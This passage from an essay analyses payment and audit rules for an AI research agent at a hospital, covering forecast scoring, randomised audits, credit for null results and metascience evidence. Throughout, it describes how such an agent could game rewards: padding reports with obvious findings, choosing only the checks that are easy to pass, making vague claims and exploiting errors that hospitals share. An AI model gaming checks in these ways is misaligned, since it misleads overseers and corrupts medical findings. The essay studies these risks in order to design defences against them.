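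In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as she could find. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in a standard paper. This 32-point gap is much smaller than the 52 points Scheel and colleagues found, although O'Mahony counted every hypothesis in a paper rather than only the first, as they did.

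Matching papers does not remove the effect of who chooses the format. Researchers with a risky hypothesis have more reason to want guaranteed publication, and careful researchers may like the format for its own sake. Tim Errington, who helped to lead a study in which registered reports also scored better on quality, said in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* that cause and effect remained uncertain because nobody had randomly assigned research to the format. The centre is now recruiting journals for randomised trials of a related format, according to its page on *The Registered Revisions Project*. A review presented in June 2026, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, still called the evidence limited.

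Preregistering a study may not be enough unless the journal also promises to publish it whatever the results. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. Editors could still see their results before deciding whether to publish them.

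Research on these reforms can have the same faults as the research they are meant to improve. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, reported a high replication rate and credited it to rigorous methods such as preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the title's claim, although they wrote in the paper that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures after seeing the data. Hullman, a computer scientist, reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation and supported the retraction.

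The retraction removes a result that people had cited to show that rigorous methods work, though it isn't evidence that those methods fail. It also shows that calling a study "preregistered" guarantees little if nobody reads the preregistration. Hullman's later work cites an analysis of 201 journal articles, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. Software or a person needs to check an agent's claim that it followed a plan.

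### Scoring the agent's forecasts

The hospital can also pay the agent for knowing how reliable its own findings are. The agent states a probability q that each finding will replicate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is

(q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better.

A surprising finding in the example has a 39% chance of replicating. If the agent says 90%, it scores 0.01 when the finding replicates and 0.81 when it fails, or 0.50 on average. If it says 39%, it scores 0.37 or 0.15, which averages 0.24. When the true chance is p, the average score is

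p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent cannot change p(1 − p) by what it says, so its best forecast is p.

It can, however, change p(1 − p) by choosing what to forecast. A finding that is certain to replicate scores zero, so an agent rewarded for a low average score will fill its reports with the obvious. The hospital can prevent this by paying for improvement on an earlier forecast. Before the research begins, specialists state the probability b that a test of each hypothesis would succeed. The agent then earns

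(b − outcome)² − (q − outcome)²

which averages (b − p)² if the agent is honest. It earns most where the specialists were most mistaken.

In the example, well-informed specialists would give a surprising hypothesis a 9% chance of passing a test and an expected one a 43% chance. No hypothesis can have more than an 80% chance, because the replication misses a fifth of real effects.

| Finding | Specialists' forecast | Agent's forecast | Average gain |
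|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising, after one significant test | 9% | 39% | 0.09 |
| Expected, after one significant test | 43% | 76% | 0.11 |
| Surprising, with conclusive evidence | 9% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Expected, with conclusive evidence | 43% | 80% | 0.14 |

After a single test, a surprising finding earns no more than an expected one, but with conclusive evidence it earns almost four times as much. An agent that exaggerates its confidence by forecasting 90% after one test of a surprising hypothesis loses 0.16 on average. Retesting the finding on new data before making the forecast nearly doubles the average gain, from 0.09 to 0.17. Of the rules considered here, this one comes closest to rewarding findings that are both surprising and true.

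Rewarding an agent for correcting specialists' forecasts depends heavily on the specialists. If they answer carelessly, the agent can earn points by correcting forecasts that no thoughtful doctor would have made, and it will look for topics where they are careless. Specialists who share in the agent's earnings could give bad forecasts on purpose.

### Audits that affect pay

All of these payments require replications, except those made on report and those for questions. At $20,000 per replication, the price in the earlier example about when to take a pill, replicating all 256 findings would cost about $5.1 million. Replicating a random tenth of them would cost about $510,000.

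The hospital can keep the incentives the same by deducting more points for each failure. Suppose it gives the agent 10 points for reporting a surprising finding, audits one finding in ten, and deducts 120 points if an audited surprising finding fails. On average the agent still earns 2.7 points per surprising finding, as it does when the hospital replicates everything and deducts 2 points for a failure. The matching deduction for an expected finding is 40 points. The agent must not know in advance which findings the hospital will audit.

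Large deductions make earnings depend on luck. An agent that reported 20 true, surprising findings would have about a one in three chance of losing 120 points at least once, because replications miss some real effects. This matters less in training, where thousands of audits average out. A small company might be unable to pay, or might close and reopen under another name, so the hospital would do better to hold back part of the payment until the audits are finished. Auditing surprising findings about three times as often as expected ones would also help, because the deduction could then be about 54 points for either kind with the same number of tests.

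Someone still has to pay for the tests. If developers pay, they have a reason to submit only findings they trust, but the cost may keep small developers out. If one hospital pays, the others get the results free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A shared fund would remove that reason to wait.

The incentives of the people who run the replications matter too. A laboratory hired by the agent's developer has a reason to find that the result holds up. A laboratory that builds its reputation by debunking findings can run small studies with 20% power, which will fail to confirm 80% of true findings. The hospital can set a minimum power in advance and pay the same fee whatever the result.

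### Credit for finding nothing

If only positive findings earn points, an agent has no reason to report that a plausible idea failed, and other agents may keep testing it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Early studies supported it, but a large 2016 replication by many laboratories found little sign of it. An AI system that retrieved only the early papers could write a well-cited proposal for treatments based on ego depletion without inventing anything.

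Chauhan tries to measure the problem using a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. But the 92% is an assumption about the literature as a whole, while the 36% comes from the Open Science Collaboration's replications of mostly positive results, so the two figures describe different groups of studies. The calculation also treats every failed replication as evidence that the hypothesis is false. If every positive result were true and replications had 80% power, the gap would still be 12 points.

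The other estimates are looser. Chauhan puts the gap at about 60 points in drug discovery and about 35 points in cancer biology, but doesn't show the subtraction behind either figure. The first estimate rests partly on one company's attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies. Chauhan says that 11 attempts succeeded, but the company confirmed only six of the studies (11%). Chauhan also argues that AI systems could amplify the gap 2.18 times. That figure comes from multiplying 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which Chauhan chose to represent bias in how a system retrieves, summarises and evaluates research. Chauhan calls all of these figures rough estimates, and they are too rough for setting payments.

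There is a case for recording null results regardless of those numbers. Chauhan proposes a database that AI systems could search, containing the hypothesis, method, effect size and confidence interval of each failed test. A hospital with such a database could avoid paying to repeat a test that had already failed.

Rewarding all null results would be a mistake, because they are easy to produce. The agent's 500 surprising hypotheses produce about 456 null results. At one point each, these would earn more than twice as much in total as the surprising findings that replicate. An agent could also produce null results deliberately by testing real effects in tiny groups of patients.

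Credit should therefore depend on precision. Suppose doctors decide that a change in cholesterol of less than 3 points would not affect treatment. A study whose confidence interval runs from −1 to +2 rules out any effect they care about and deserves credit. One whose interval runs from −10 to +12 rules out very little. The question must also be one that somebody wanted answered. Otherwise, the agent could collect points by showing precisely that cholesterol does not depend on the last digit of a patient's record number. Rewarding improvement on specialists' forecasts prevents this, since nobody would have expected the digit to matter. If the specialists had expected a real effect, conclusive evidence against it would receive a reward of 0.14, the same as conclusive evidence for it.

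### Paying for attempts to refute a claim

Fa and Culjak propose that an agent should publish each claim with its best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations, such as a confounding factor or a measurement error, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Journals would ask for an analysis that anyone can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to look for flaws in it. Fa and Culjak argue that scientists have long known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time they could spend writing another paper. An agent that can run an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

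If an agent is rewarded when its claim survives checks, and it also chooses the checks, it can run 50 and report only the five that the claim passed most easily. A check that 90% of false claims would also pass provides almost no evidence for the claim, however severe it sounds. The hospital could reward a second agent for refuting claims, but that agent would then gain from raising trivial objections. One remedy is to reward it only when correcting the fault it finds changes the conclusion.

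Refuting a claim also takes more time and money when it requires data beyond the existing dataset. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that could prove a claim wrong, but those experiments still require laboratories and patients' time.

### Do the borrowed reforms work?

Most of these ideas come from metascience, the study of how research is done, and some researchers doubt they deserve so much trust. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), Hullman examined 23 recent papers that propose signs of quality for AI reviewers to look for, such as replication, preregistration and results that survive changes to the analysis. She objects to ranking or rejecting research by signs of quality that nobody has properly validated, but not to AI systems that look for plagiarism, fake citations or code that fails to reproduce the reported numbers.

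Of her examples, replication matters most for a payment rule. A real effect can fail to replicate if the test is weak or the original claim was too broad, and a false one can replicate every time, as when an AI model keeps outscoring other models because its training data included the test answers. In the earlier example of faulty software, if the hospital paid for every surprising finding that passed a retest on the same records, 74% of the money would go to errors.

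Hullman also argues that a sign of quality can help with one decision but not another. Using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, she calculated how much it helps to know whether a result was significant or had replicated. Both facts helped in judging whether the effect was large compared with the noise, but neither improved decisions about whether the reported direction of the effect was right. She warns that requiring preregistration would penalise exploratory work, which often has no hypothesis to register.

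Hullman's paper makes a strong case against a universal score for good science, but a weaker one against a hospital scoring findings for a single decision, because the hospital can write down its assumptions, as she recommends. It might state that a replication at a second hospital will inform a decision about prescribing a painkiller, and that the replication is useful only if the two hospitals' software does not share the same faults. It should also say how people might misread the result and how developers might adapt to the rule. Hullman does not claim that these steps would prove the rule right, but they would give critics something specific to dispute.

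### When the check becomes the target

Hullman expects developers and researchers to adapt to any measure that affects their rewards. She draws on economic research showing that people who are paid for the measurable part of a job put less effort into the rest. An agent trained to produce findings that replicate could learn to make vague claims, such as that sleep is related to health, because almost any new data will support them. It could avoid rare diseases, where replications have little statistical power. Without anyone intending it, the agent could also learn which errors two hospitals have in common, because findings based on those errors keep earning points.

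The hospital can partly guard against rewarding errors by requiring precise claims. The agent would have to state the size of the effect and the patients it applies to, and would be rewarded only if the replication agreed with both. The hospital can also use different hospitals for the replications from one round of training to the next, so that only very widespread errors keep earning rewards.

The hospital also needs a check that never affects training. Suppose 80% of the agent's findings pass the replications it trains on, but only 50% of a random sample pass equally powered replications at a second hospital, whose results the agent has never received. The agent has probably learned to pass the first check in ways that do not make its findings true. Basing the reward on the second hospital's results as well might help for a while, but the first hospital would then need a third to find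 out whether it did.
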